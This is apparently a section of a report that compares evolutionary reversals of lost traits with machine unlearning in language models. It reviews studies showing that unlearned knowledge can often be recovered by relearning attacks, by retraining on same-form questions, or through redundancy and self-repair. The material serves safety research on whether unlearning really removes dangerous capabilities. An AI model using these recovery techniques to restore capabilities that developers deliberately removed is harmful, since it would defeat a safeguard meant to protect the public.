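Several Cretaceous snakes, including *Eupodophis*, had well-developed hind legs. Palaeontologists first thought these snakes had kept the legs of their ancestors, but later study of their skulls suggested that they belonged among snakes that had already lost their legs. If so, small changes in gene regulation could have brought the legs back. However, the evidence that snakes kept the genes for making legs is stronger than the evidence that legs returned.

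### Wasps that only seemed to have stopped making fat

Parasitic wasps grow up by eating another insect, including its fat. A 2010 comparison of species suggested that the wasps' common ancestor lost the ability to make fat more than 200 million years ago, and that at least three lineages regained it. Most of the species that regained it attack many kinds of host.

Some of the same researchers later found a different explanation (Visser, Alborn and colleagues, 2021, *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps*). They raised daughters of the same mothers on two species of fruit fly, one storing about 63 micrograms of fat and the other about 91. They then fed the adult wasps honey mixed with heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen traceable in newly made fat. Across 17 families, the wasps generally made fat if they had grown up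 in the lean flies and did not if they had grown up in the fat ones.

The two fly species might have differed in something other than fat, so the team also raised the fatter species on food with a hundredth of the usual sugar. This reduced its stored fat to 52 micrograms, and three of the four wasp populations tested on these flies made fat. This is plasticity, the ability of an organism to develop or behave differently in different environments without a change in its genes.

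A switch that is rarely under selection might still decay. Visser and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 individuals, each with a small network of genes that controlled when it made fat. The networks started out responding correctly every time. If lean conditions never returned, they ended up right only half the time, no better than chance. If variable conditions returned about once in 100 generations, performance dropped at first but later rose above 90 per cent. Even a return once in 1,000 generations was enough for performance above 75 per cent. The surviving networks had become less sensitive to mutation.

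The wasps may never have lost the ability, in which case they didn't regain it. For *Parasitic wasps do not lack lipogenesis* (2021), Ruther and colleagues fed wasps labelled glucose and found that the wasps turned it into fatty acids, the building blocks of fat. A reply, *Parasitoids lack adult lipid accumulation, despite functioning fatty acid biosynthesis machinery*, accepts this result for 13 species but says that adult parasitoids don't build up fat. It adds that earlier studies should have distinguished making fatty acids from storing fat. Many of those studies had weighed the fat in groups of wasps before and after feeding, and a wasp that burns fat as fast as it makes it will show no gain. The original evidence for a loss was therefore weak.

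### Galactose genes from another yeast

A lineage can also recover a trait by acquiring genes from a relative that never lost them. Forni and colleagues call this route hemiplasy, meaning that a gene's family tree differs from that of the species that carry it. Hemiplasy can result from interbreeding, as in Borowsky's crosses between blind cavefish, or from horizontal gene transfer, in which DNA passes between organisms that are not parent and offspring.

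Many yeasts can live on the sugar galactose. They need three enzymes to convert it into a form that can enter the cell's main energy pathway. The genes for these enzymes often lie side by side, so one piece of DNA can carry all three. Several lineages lost the genes independently, and some regained them by horizontal transfer tens of millions of years later. According to *Signatures of optimal codon usage in metabolic genes inform budding yeast ecology*, the gene clusters in three major groups of yeast probably came from a fourth, called CUG-Ser1.

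Marshall's time limit doesn't apply to a case like this. The donor yeasts used the genes all along, so selection kept them working however long the recipients had lived without them. But the recipients needed a donor, so a yeast whose relatives had all lost the pathway could not have regained it this way.

### Teeth without enamel in chickens

Birds lost their teeth in the Late Cretaceous, more than 66 million years ago, and no known bird species has regained them. Marshall and colleagues dismissed the result of a famous experiment on "hen's teeth" as probably an artefact. In 2006, however, other researchers described the beginnings of teeth, similar to alligators' first teeth, in chicken embryos with a mutation called *talpid²*. The mutation also causes extra digits and a deformed face, and the embryos die before hatching.

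The teeth had no enamel and no true dentine, the hard tissue beneath enamel. Birds still have working versions of the genes that mark out where a tooth will form, such as *Pitx2* and *Pax9*, but *AMELX* and *AMBN*, which help to build the hard tissues, no longer work. Forni and colleagues think the early steps survived because feathers and scales use much of the same machinery. Jackman and colleagues suggest that the horny covering of the beak may also have helped to preserve these steps.

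The chicken result fits Marshall's rule better than his dismissal of hen's teeth might suggest, because the surviving genes are the ones that have other functions. In the terms this report uses for AI models, a bird's ability to make teeth is degraded. Restarting the old programme gets the embryo part of the way to a tooth, but no signal can make the broken enamel genes produce enamel.

The nine-banded armadillo seems to be at an earlier stage of the same decay. Meredith and colleagues found a frameshift in its enamelin gene, but no frameshifts or stop signals in three other genes involved in enamel, including *AMELX* and *AMBN*. Even so, DeSalle notes that enamel never returned after the enamelin gene decayed in any of the placental mammals Meredith and colleagues sampled.

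### Swimming again within four days

Evolution can sometimes replace a missing part instead of repairing it. In *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system*, Taylor, Mulley and colleagues (2015) studied *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a soil bacterium that swims with whip-like flagella. They deleted *fleQ*, the gene for the protein that switches on flagellum production. The bacteria also couldn't make the slippery substance they needed to slide. They couldn't move across the soft agar they were placed on, and soon used up the food around them.

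Within 96 hours, descendants were spreading across the plate. In the line that the team examined most closely, this took two single-letter mutations:

1. A mutation in *ntrB* (T97P, which replaces one amino acid at position 97) produced bacteria that spread slowly. The NtrB protein normally activates another protein, NtrC, when nitrogen is scarce, and NtrC then turns on the genes for taking up nitrogen. The mutation apparently left too much NtrC active, and some of it began to turn on flagellar genes as well.
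2. A mutation in *ntrC* (R442C) changed the part of NtrC that attaches to DNA. Flagellar genes became as active as in normal bacteria, the nitrogen genes became less active, and the bacteria spread quickly.

NtrC could take over because it is a distant relative of FleQ, with 30 per cent of its amino acids in common and a similar overall structure. Unlike a backup gene with two jobs, it couldn't make up for the loss of *fleQ* before the mutations. The repair also made both mutants grow poorly when ammonium was their only source of nitrogen, probably because they took up toxic amounts of it.

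Other populations followed much the same path. Some began with a mutation in *glnA* or *glnK*, which also affect NtrC's activity, but every fast-spreading strain in the study had a mutation in *ntrC*. *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution* attributes much of this regularity to a spot in the DNA that mutates unusually easily. NtrC belongs to a family of 22 related regulators, and *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes* reports that bacteria without *ntrC* could regain motility through a different one.

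The speed of this repair is weak evidence of how easily traits lost long ago could return. The researchers had removed one regulator, and the genes for building flagella had had no time to decay. If the bacteria had gone a few million years without flagella, a new regulator would probably have had few working genes to switch on. Selection was also very strong, because bacteria that couldn't move starved.

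### When the family tree misleads

Outside the laboratory, biologists infer most reversals from family trees, because a complex trait can take millions of years to disappear and return. Stick insects, for example, include many winged species, but their last common ancestor seems to have been wingless, which would mean that wings returned several times.

A simple case shows how much such an inference depends on its assumptions. Suppose that one winged species belongs to a group of otherwise wingless insects. Perhaps the ancestor of the group lost its wings and this species regained them. Or perhaps its own line always had wings, and k other branches lost them separately. If a is the chance of losing wings on any one branch and b is the chance of regaining them, then, ignoring differences in branch length,

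chance of one loss and one return / chance of k losses = (a × b) / a^k = b / a^(k − 1)

If a is 0.1 and there are four wingless branches, a return is the more likely explanation only if b is greater than 0.001. So the answer depends on how hard it is to regain wings, which is what the biologist wanted to find out. More wingless branches strengthen the case for a return.

Real analyses use more complex statistics, but these can go wrong too. The tree may be inaccurate. Many methods assume that the earliest ancestor was equally likely to have or lack the trait, but if losses are permanent, it must have had any trait that its descendants inherited. If wingless insects split into new species more often than winged ones, they will come to outnumber them in the tree, and their ancestor may wrongly appear to have been wingless. Interbreeding can also look like a reversal. The fish *Tomeurus gracilis*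 lays eggs although its relatives bear live young, and the most likely explanation is that an ancestor interbred with an egg-laying species.

Forni and colleagues accept these problems but think several reversals still hold under the latest methods, including wings in stick insects, the tadpole stage in frogs, and egg-laying in lizards and snakes. Jackman and colleagues are less sure about egg-laying. Even in the sand boa, where eggs seem to have returned after about 60 million years, they say the shell may be a new structure that resembles the old one. *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches* objects that many published exceptions to Dollo's law lack dates for the loss and the return. Those dates are needed to check whether the old genes could have survived in between.

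### Old machinery or a new version?

Forni and colleagues suggest distinguishing reactivation from fresh evolution by looking at how the trait develops. A trait that uses the same controlling genes in the same tissue and position as before has probably been reactivated, while one that uses different genes in a different tissue and position has evolved afresh. The lynx's molar looks like reactivation. The clearest cases of fresh evolution involve genes from other organisms. *Evidence for loss and reacquisition of alcoholic fermentation* (Gonçalves, Wisecaver and colleagues, 2018) describes how one group of yeasts that live in flower nectar regained the ability to ferment sugar into alcohol after losing it. Forni and colleagues attribute the ability's return to bacterial genes that are not versions of the ones the yeasts had lost.

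They also say that they know of no case in which a species restored a lost trait by taking over genes from another of its traits. The *Pseudomonas* experiment comes close. The original genes built the flagella, but a protein from the nitrogen system switched those genes on. A returning trait can therefore be partly old and partly new, and its appearance alone won't show how much of the old machinery survived.

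## Does unlearning erase a capability or suppress it?

Chickens have no teeth, but their embryos can begin to form them, so a missing trait is weak evidence that its genes are gone. Similarly, a model that no longer shows a capability after unlearning may still have it, because most unlearning methods only have to change the model's outputs.

### Three ways to make a model forget

The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. If y is the right answer to question x, training minimises

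log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Ordinary training pushes this number up. The trouble is that it has no lowest value. Reducing p from a hundredth to a thousandth counts for as much as reducing it from a tenth to a hundredth, so training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The model may end up writing nonsense on every subject.

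Negative preference optimisation slows this down by comparing p with p₀, the probability before unlearning. In the survey by Ren and colleagues its objective is equivalent to minimising

(2/β) × log[1 + (p/p₀)^β]

where β is a fixed positive number. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

2(p/p₀)^β / [1 + (p/p₀)^β]

The factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. If every word in a 50-word answer has become ten times less likely, p/p₀ is 10⁻⁵⁰. With β at 0.1, the step is 0.002 per cent of the gradient-ascent step, so training has practically stopped making the answer less likely.

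Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the signals inside the network. It picks a layer and a random direction u, and minimises

‖h(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers that the layer produces, h₀ is the list it produced before unlearning, and c sets the size of the random target. The first term pushes h for forbidden text towards that target, which has no meaning. The second term keeps h for other text close to h₀, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

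The other two methods also need a term for the retain set. Developers can add the ordinary loss on that set, which turns gradient ascent into the gradient difference method. They can instead add the KL divergence between the old and new models' probabilities on that set, which penalises any change in the answers.

None of these objectives measures how much information is left in the weights. Gradient ascent succeeds as soon as the right answer is improbable, which may require only a small change near the output. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation as attempts at removal and RMU as suppression, but they know of no theory that guarantees removal by any of them. *K-Bench* (2026) describes another family of methods that can't erase anything, because they leave the weights unchanged and alter the input, the internal signals or the output while the model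 is running.

### Forgotten questions still stand out

A model that had really forgotten something should treat questions about it like questions about things it never learned. Ren and colleagues describe a test of this on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. The researchers compared the network's internal signals for questions about three groups of authors: those it was meant to remember, those it was meant to forget, and those it had never been trained on. Before unlearning, the signals for all three groups were similar. Afterwards, the signals for the first and third groups were still close together, but those for the authors it was meant to forget had moved far away. The more effective an unlearning method seemed from the model's answers, the larger this separation tended to be.

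The model also failed ordinary questions when they were placed next to questions about the forgotten material. That material seems to act as a signal that triggers bad answers, since ignorance of it doesn't explain why the model would fail an ordinary question.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise found that a model can pass tests of its output while its internal signals differ from those of a model retrained without the data. But a separate cluster only shows that the network can distinguish the forgotten questions from others, not that it still stores the answers.

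### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal: the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, meaning that nobody could learn anything about the answer by studying the weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after successful unlearning should be the same, apart from the random variation of training.

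Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so they estimate it by retraining:

1. Choose facts that nobody could infer from one another, and divide them at random into five groups, here of 157 facts each.
2. Apply unlearning to all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
4. Test it on the fifth.

The retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact, but it can't teach the model the answers in the fifth group. The researchers used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the result wouldn't depend on one format. They also tried six learning rates and kept the best result, because they wanted to measure how much anyone could recover.

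The score is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

The figure of at least 88 per cent for facts from pretraining is this recovery rate. It dates from 2024 and applies to the methods of the time: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right, so the rate would be above zero even after complete erasure. If the original model scored 80 per cent, it would be 25/80, or 31 per cent.

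Deeb and Roger checked that the test would detect facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model random birth years while the second half of its layers was frozen, until it reached 98 per cent accuracy. Then they froze the first half and ran unlearning on the second, so the layers that had learned the facts didn't change. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the birth years targeted for unlearning and stayed at 82 per cent on others of the same kind. Retraining raised accuracy on the targeted ones to 83 per cent.

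Even when RMU was applied strongly enough to lower the model's accuracy on unrelated questions to 25 per cent, retraining still restored most of the forgotten dates. Unlearning can therefore badly damage a model's other abilities without erasing the information it targets.

Low recovery is weaker evidence, partly because retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest if the unlearning method had hidden each fact in a different part of the network. High recovery can also mislead if the test is powerful enough to supply the answer itself. Ren and colleagues mention that tuning the numbers fed into the network can make a model produce facts it never learned.

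Comparing the unlearned model with one that was never taught the capability guards against this second error. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) took image classifiers that had unlearned one class of objects and tried to recover that class by readjusting only the final layer, without using any real images. Only some of the unlearning methods left the class more recoverable than it was in a network that had never seen it.

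Researchers still use versions of the held-out test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods once each has reduced accuracy on the forget set by the same amount, since a model that forgot less has less to regain.

### Facts from fine-tuning are easier to remove

Deeb and Roger got a very different result for birth years the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Most were again recoverable after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35 per cent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100 per cent, a model that had never seen these birth years would have a recovery rate of up to about 31 per cent, so the latter two methods may have nearly erased the facts.

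*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in models that handle both images and text. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the models forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the difference. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning perfectly removes a fact added by fine-tuning, without losing any pretrained knowledge. There is no such earlier version to restore for a fact learned in pretraining. Under the paper's assumptions, forgetting that fact always means losing some of the model's other knowledge.

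Many benchmarks, such as TOFU, first fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether an unlearning method can remove them. Good results on these benchmarks may be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge the model learned from millions of documents. Ren and colleagues add that newly fine-tuned facts are prone to ordinary forgetting, so some of the apparent success may not be due to the unlearning method.

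### When does the loss become irreversible?

Xu and colleagues looked for the point at which retraining stops working. They gave Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, 100 unlearning requests in a row, using gradient ascent at three learning rates. Then they retrained it once on the forgotten texts. To see how far the network had changed inside, they found the two directions in which each layer's signals originally varied most, and measured how far the average signal had moved within that plane:

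mean PCA distance = average over all layers of |new position − original position|

The original model scored 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. Each cell in the table gives the value after unlearning, followed by the value after retraining.

| Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set | Mean PCA distance on the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
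| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

The third model differed from the other two in internal distance before any retraining, and the range of its distances over four repeated runs didn't overlap with theirs. Judged by accuracy alone, all three models would seem ruined.

The recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that unlearning only suppressed the capability, because the retraining used those same texts. The model even passed its original score, which suggests that retraining taught it something new. The retain set is more informative, because accuracy rose from 14.4 to 65.2 per cent on texts that weren't in the retraining data. Much of what came back was probably general language skill, but the model must have kept that skill in some form after unlearning.

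In the irreversible case, the model could no longer do anything, which defeats the purpose of unlearning. Xu and colleagues wanted to find a permanent loss confined to the target, but didn't in their main experiments. A tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

They came closest with a method that changes only the most influential weights. It cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5. They call this "seemingly irreversible", but the retraining included none of the forgotten material, so this test was much easier to pass than the earlier one. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, a large drop for a method meant to affect only the target.

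Whether a loss counts as reversible therefore depends partly on how much retraining researchers try. Xu and colleagues fix this amount in advance, which makes their comparisons fair, but a larger amount could change a model's category.

### Transplanting signals between models

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) instead tests whether one model can recover the forgotten fact from another model's internal activations. It uses three versions of a model: a full one trained on everything, a never-taught one trained on everything except the forget set, and the unlearned one.

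They give all three the same question and answer. Then they take the signals at one layer of the never-taught model, put them in place of the full model's signals at that layer, and let the full model finish the calculation. If the layer normally carries the fact, the full model's log-probability for the right answer drops by some amount, D₁. They repeat this with signals from the unlearned model and get a second drop, D₂. For that layer

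share erased = D₂ / D₁

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the never-taught model's signals lower the log-probability by 2 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, a quarter of the fact has gone from that layer. The final score averages over the layers that carry the fact, giving more weight to those with a larger D₁.

As a check, they scored one-billion-weight models trained without part of the forget set. A model trained without a tenth of it scored 0.15, and one trained without half scored 0.50. They then tested how well 20 measures could separate 30 models that had learned the material from 30 that hadn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own measure reached 0.97. A common measure, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the right one, reached 0.72. Centred kernel alignment, which Xu and colleagues also use, compares the overall arrangement of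 two models' signals and reached only 0.65. It may be good at detecting a collapsed network but poor at detecting a single missing fact.

However, this test examines a network's signals, not its weights. RMU scrambles the signals on purpose, so a model might score as erased even though a little retraining would bring the fact back. Deeb and Roger make the same objection to simpler tools that read facts from a network's signals, because those tools found little in RMU models that could still be made to give the answers. The test also needs a model that was never taught the fact, which developers can rarely afford to train when the knowledge comes from pretraining.

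### Sentence structure matters more than topic

Unlearned models sometimes recover a fact after training on harmless text that doesn't contain it. The usual explanation was that the text and the fact shared a topic, so text about Harry Potter would bring back other facts about Harry Potter. A benchmark called BLUR supported this explanation. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws in BLUR's comparison. The sets of retraining text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it. When every set was given the same number of steps and the best result from each was compared, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about Harry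 Potter did.

They then tested sentence structure directly. They started from a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights that had learned 20 questions and answers about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors, and applied unlearning to ten of the authors. The target was the authors' full names, which the test asked for by giving a birthplace and date of birth. They compared two kinds of retraining data:

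- other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born
- questions in the same form as the target questions, but about different authors

To measure how alike two sentences are, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence)

For example, the words "cart" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.75. The questions of the same form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

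Under all three unlearning methods tested, retraining on same-form questions restored the names more effectively than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, while a few steps on same-form questions brought names back.

The questions about the same authors contain the missing names, so any gain from them could be new learning. But the same-form questions contain none of those names, and nobody could guess a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti from a date of birth, so the names recovered with these questions must have come from the model's weights.

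Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to unlearning having mainly suppressed the standard way of beginning an answer, which training on any question of the same form could restore. They split each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself, and compared the loss on each. During unlearning, the loss on the stock phrasing grew faster than the loss on the name. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, this imbalance and most of the recovery disappeared.

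The evidence is weaker outside TOFU. In the Harry Potter test, the three sets were about equally similar to the target (0.19, 0.18 and 0.18), and recovery was nearly equal too. This is consistent with similarity affecting recovery, but similarity varied too little to establish this.

This finding also matters for Deeb and Roger's test, which uses the same format for the retraining facts and the test facts. The shared format is a strength if the aim is to recover as much as possible. A developer who retrained on differently worded facts might see little recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

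### Less recovery after more unlearning

In some studies, recovery is only partial. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), Song, Guo and Lin wanted a model that would behave like a beginner, so that human students could practise teaching it. They collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming and had Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, unlearn between 10 and 50 per cent of the questions on the 16 most common topics. They repeated each run five times.

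The original model answered about 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 75 per cent after it unlearned 10 per cent of the questions, and to below 50 per cent once it had unlearned 40 per cent or more. Retraining on the forgotten questions improved accuracy in every case but never fully restored it. The remaining gap was wider when the model had unlearned 30 to 50 per cent of the questions, even though it was then retrained on more data.

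Song and colleagues carried out the unlearning through a LoRA adapter, and removing it would restore the original model with all its knowledge of Python. Incomplete recovery in this experiment therefore can't mean that more of the ability was permanently lost each time, although it looks that way. It shows only that this kind of retraining didn't fully overcome what the adapter had learned. The unlearning had trained the model to give plausible wrong answers, which may be harder to undo than training it not to answer.

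The gains from retraining are also ambiguous. The retraining supplied the correct answers to the forgotten questions, and in a second version another language model explained the model's mistakes to it. The explanations worked better than the bare answers, but they might also do so for a student who had never known Python. Without a model that had never been taught Python for comparison, we can't say how much of either gain was recovery.

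### Recalled or reinvented?

Random birth years suit a relearning test because nobody can work them out. Many capabilities are different, since a model that has truly lost a method for solving a problem might work out the method again from other things it knows, much as the *Pseudomonas* bacteria regained swimming without the gene they had lost.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to study this question in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* For each of 20 well-known algorithms, they made a separate unlearned version of each of three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They first trained the model to decline questions about the algorithm, then used reinforcement learning, in which another model gave a reward of 1 to any readable answer that revealed nothing about the algorithm and 0 to all others. Afterwards, the models revealed nothing about the algorithm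 in 90 to 96 per cent of test questions on average.

Next they set a programming problem that only an efficient method could solve within the time limit. Each model could run code, submit solutions and get comments on its failures from a copy of itself. It had 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step description in words. The table gives some results for one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

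| Algorithm and its purpose | Test questions that revealed nothing | Solved, no hint | Solved, general hint | Solved, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighbouring numbers) | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Dijkstra (shortest route) | 72% | 56% | 70% | 86% |
| Prim (cheapest connecting network) | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Moore vote (majority item in a list) | 97% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
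| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Without hints, the three models between them found 11 of the 20 algorithms. All 11 were among the easier ones, as rated by a programming website, and none was among the six rated hardest. This is what one would expect if the models were working the algorithms out. Kadane's algorithm, for example, is short enough that a model could plausibly rebuild it from general programming skill.

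Recall could produce the same pattern, so some of these solutions may come more from memory than from invention. Simple algorithms appear in a lot of code, often without their names, and the unlearning used only questions about the concept, not programming tasks. The unlearning was also least complete for Dijkstra's algorithm. More than a quarter of the test questions still elicited some knowledge of it.

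A failure to produce an algorithm is just as hard to interpret, because it can't show that the knowledge is gone. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the weights of four models unchanged and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. Their success rate still fell by 23 percentage points on average. The name seems to help a model retrieve the algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent such algorithms, because any leftover knowledge could only help. But unlearning also weakened the models somewhat in general. The 12-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 68 per cent on average, and to 46 per cent in the version that had unlearned one text-compression algorithm. A weakened model, or one that has learned to decline, may fail to invent something it could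 have invented before. The models are also small. Zhao and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a system built on larger models, which has found algorithms better than the best human ones for some tasks.

Comparing the unlearned model with one that was never taught the capability could help distinguish recall from reinvention, since the never-taught model has nothing to recall. If both solved the problem equally easily, the capability would count as erased, even though both models could still do the task. Complete erasure is therefore enough to keep a dangerous ability out of a model only if the model can't rebuild it from what it is allowed to keep.

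## Is redundancy the reason unlearned abilities return?

Redundancy is one of three explanations that fit the return of unlearned abilities. A yeast cell can survive the loss of a gene when another gene does the same job. Similarly, the model may have stored each fact twice, and unlearning may have damaged only one copy. The other two explanations don't require a second copy.

| Explanation | Closest match in genetics | What should bring the ability back |
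|---|---|---|
| Spare parts: another component can do the same job | Redundancy | The spare taking over from the damaged component |
| Distributed storage: each fact is spread over weights that also hold other facts | None close | Relearning some of the forgotten facts, even unrelated ones |
| Shared components: the ability relies on parts that retained abilities also use | Pleiotropy | Training on other material that uses the same parts |

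Redundancy can explain recovery only if a spare component stays inactive throughout unlearning and starts working during retraining. A spare that took over at once would prevent the ability from disappearing. Unlearning also continues until the model stops giving the answer, so it would suppress any spare that had begun to supply it.

### Compensation without training

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each word. Every layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of each possible next word. Researchers often study what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its output on unrelated text.

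McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the layers of a seven-billion-weight model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a player was known for. When they ablated a layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often added more to the score of the model's top answer. Some later neurons that normally lower that score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score. The changes occurred within a single pass through the network, with no training.

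Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text. They found that many of the later layers compensated, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Some of it came from the final normalisation layer. Removing a head usually shrinks the total signal, so this layer scales up what is left, including other heads' support for the same word. They roughly estimated that this rescaling alone made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution, although no other component had taken over its job.

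They traced another part of the compensation to neurons that counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 10 points to the right word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 10, even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

### Backups or brakes?

The best-known candidates for real spares are attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9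 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Geneticists look for the same pattern when they delete two yeast genes at once.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the main component works. They therefore measured how much more each head mattered after the three main heads were removed. This measure identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best measure taken from the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

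Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components were never dormant. They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal that decided the answer. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, the researchers varied the strength λ of their signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer:

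contribution = own contribution + γ × λ

The contribution of a spare that switches on when the main signal fails should stay flat and then rise, whereas that of a brake that responds in proportion to the signal should follow a straight line with a negative slope, γ. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they were opposing the main signal even in the undamaged model. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contribution at two others to within about 9 per cent of its range.

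Past a certain dose, some of the heads that had opposed the right answer began to support it, as a backup would. But the change was gradual and had begun at the smallest doses. The same team tested ten heads in the GPT-2 circuit and found that seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' measurements, because a head that stops opposing an answer also becomes more important when the main heads are gone. Their theorem shows that a silent backup could go undetected, but it doesn't show that these eight heads are silent. At least some of them probably aren't silent, since measures taken from the intact model identified the backups somewhat better than chance.

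Opposition between components also seems to be common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. In the open model OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through pretraining, had appeared by 21 per cent, and kept strengthening despite weight decay. If one layer exists partly to correct another, removing the corrected layer will always look less harmful than it should.

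Much of what looks like redundancy in language models may therefore be a drop in suppression. In either case the compensation is immediate, whereas unlearned knowledge usually needs training to return. Xu and colleagues rounded an unlearned model's weights to four bits each, which changes nearly all of them slightly, but the knowledge returned only when they trained the weights again.

### Would training maintain a spare?

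Selection doesn't preserve a gene that has a perfect substitute. Likewise, if changing the weights of a backup circuit in a network has no effect on the output, their gradient is zero, and weight decay gradually shrinks them. A backup circuit can't last through a long pretraining run unless something keeps it in use.

Two copies that both work all the time are a different matter. Suppose that two weights read the same input, so that

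prediction = (w₁ + w₂) × x

Both weights get the same gradient, and weight decay gradually removes any difference between them. If the ideal total is 1, each ends up at about 0.5. Training maintains both, but neither can replace the other, since removing one halves the output. Half the output may still be enough for a yes-or-no answer, so the network can appear to have a spare even though each weight supplies only half the total.

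Dropout could preserve a true spare. This training method switches off random parts of the network at each step, so the rest of the network has to manage without them. It closely matches the genetic model in which a second gene is useful because the first sometimes fails during development. If the main component is missing in a share δ of steps, the spare gets a gradient in those steps. The balance between training and weight decay derived earlier then gives

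spare's strength = ideal strength × δ / (δ + λ)

where λ is again the strength of weight decay. With both numbers at 0.1, the spare keeps half of its ideal strength. Unlike the second gene, the spare has no threshold below which it disappears, and only gets weaker as dropout becomes rarer.

The researchers who discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 suspected that dropout had produced them. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes break a component, which would favour networks that can compensate. Dropout may even discourage cancellation between neighbouring layers, because a correction is risky if the thing it corrects may be missing. The two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no such cancellation, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, both have designs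 that include dropout, but two families are too few to settle the matter.

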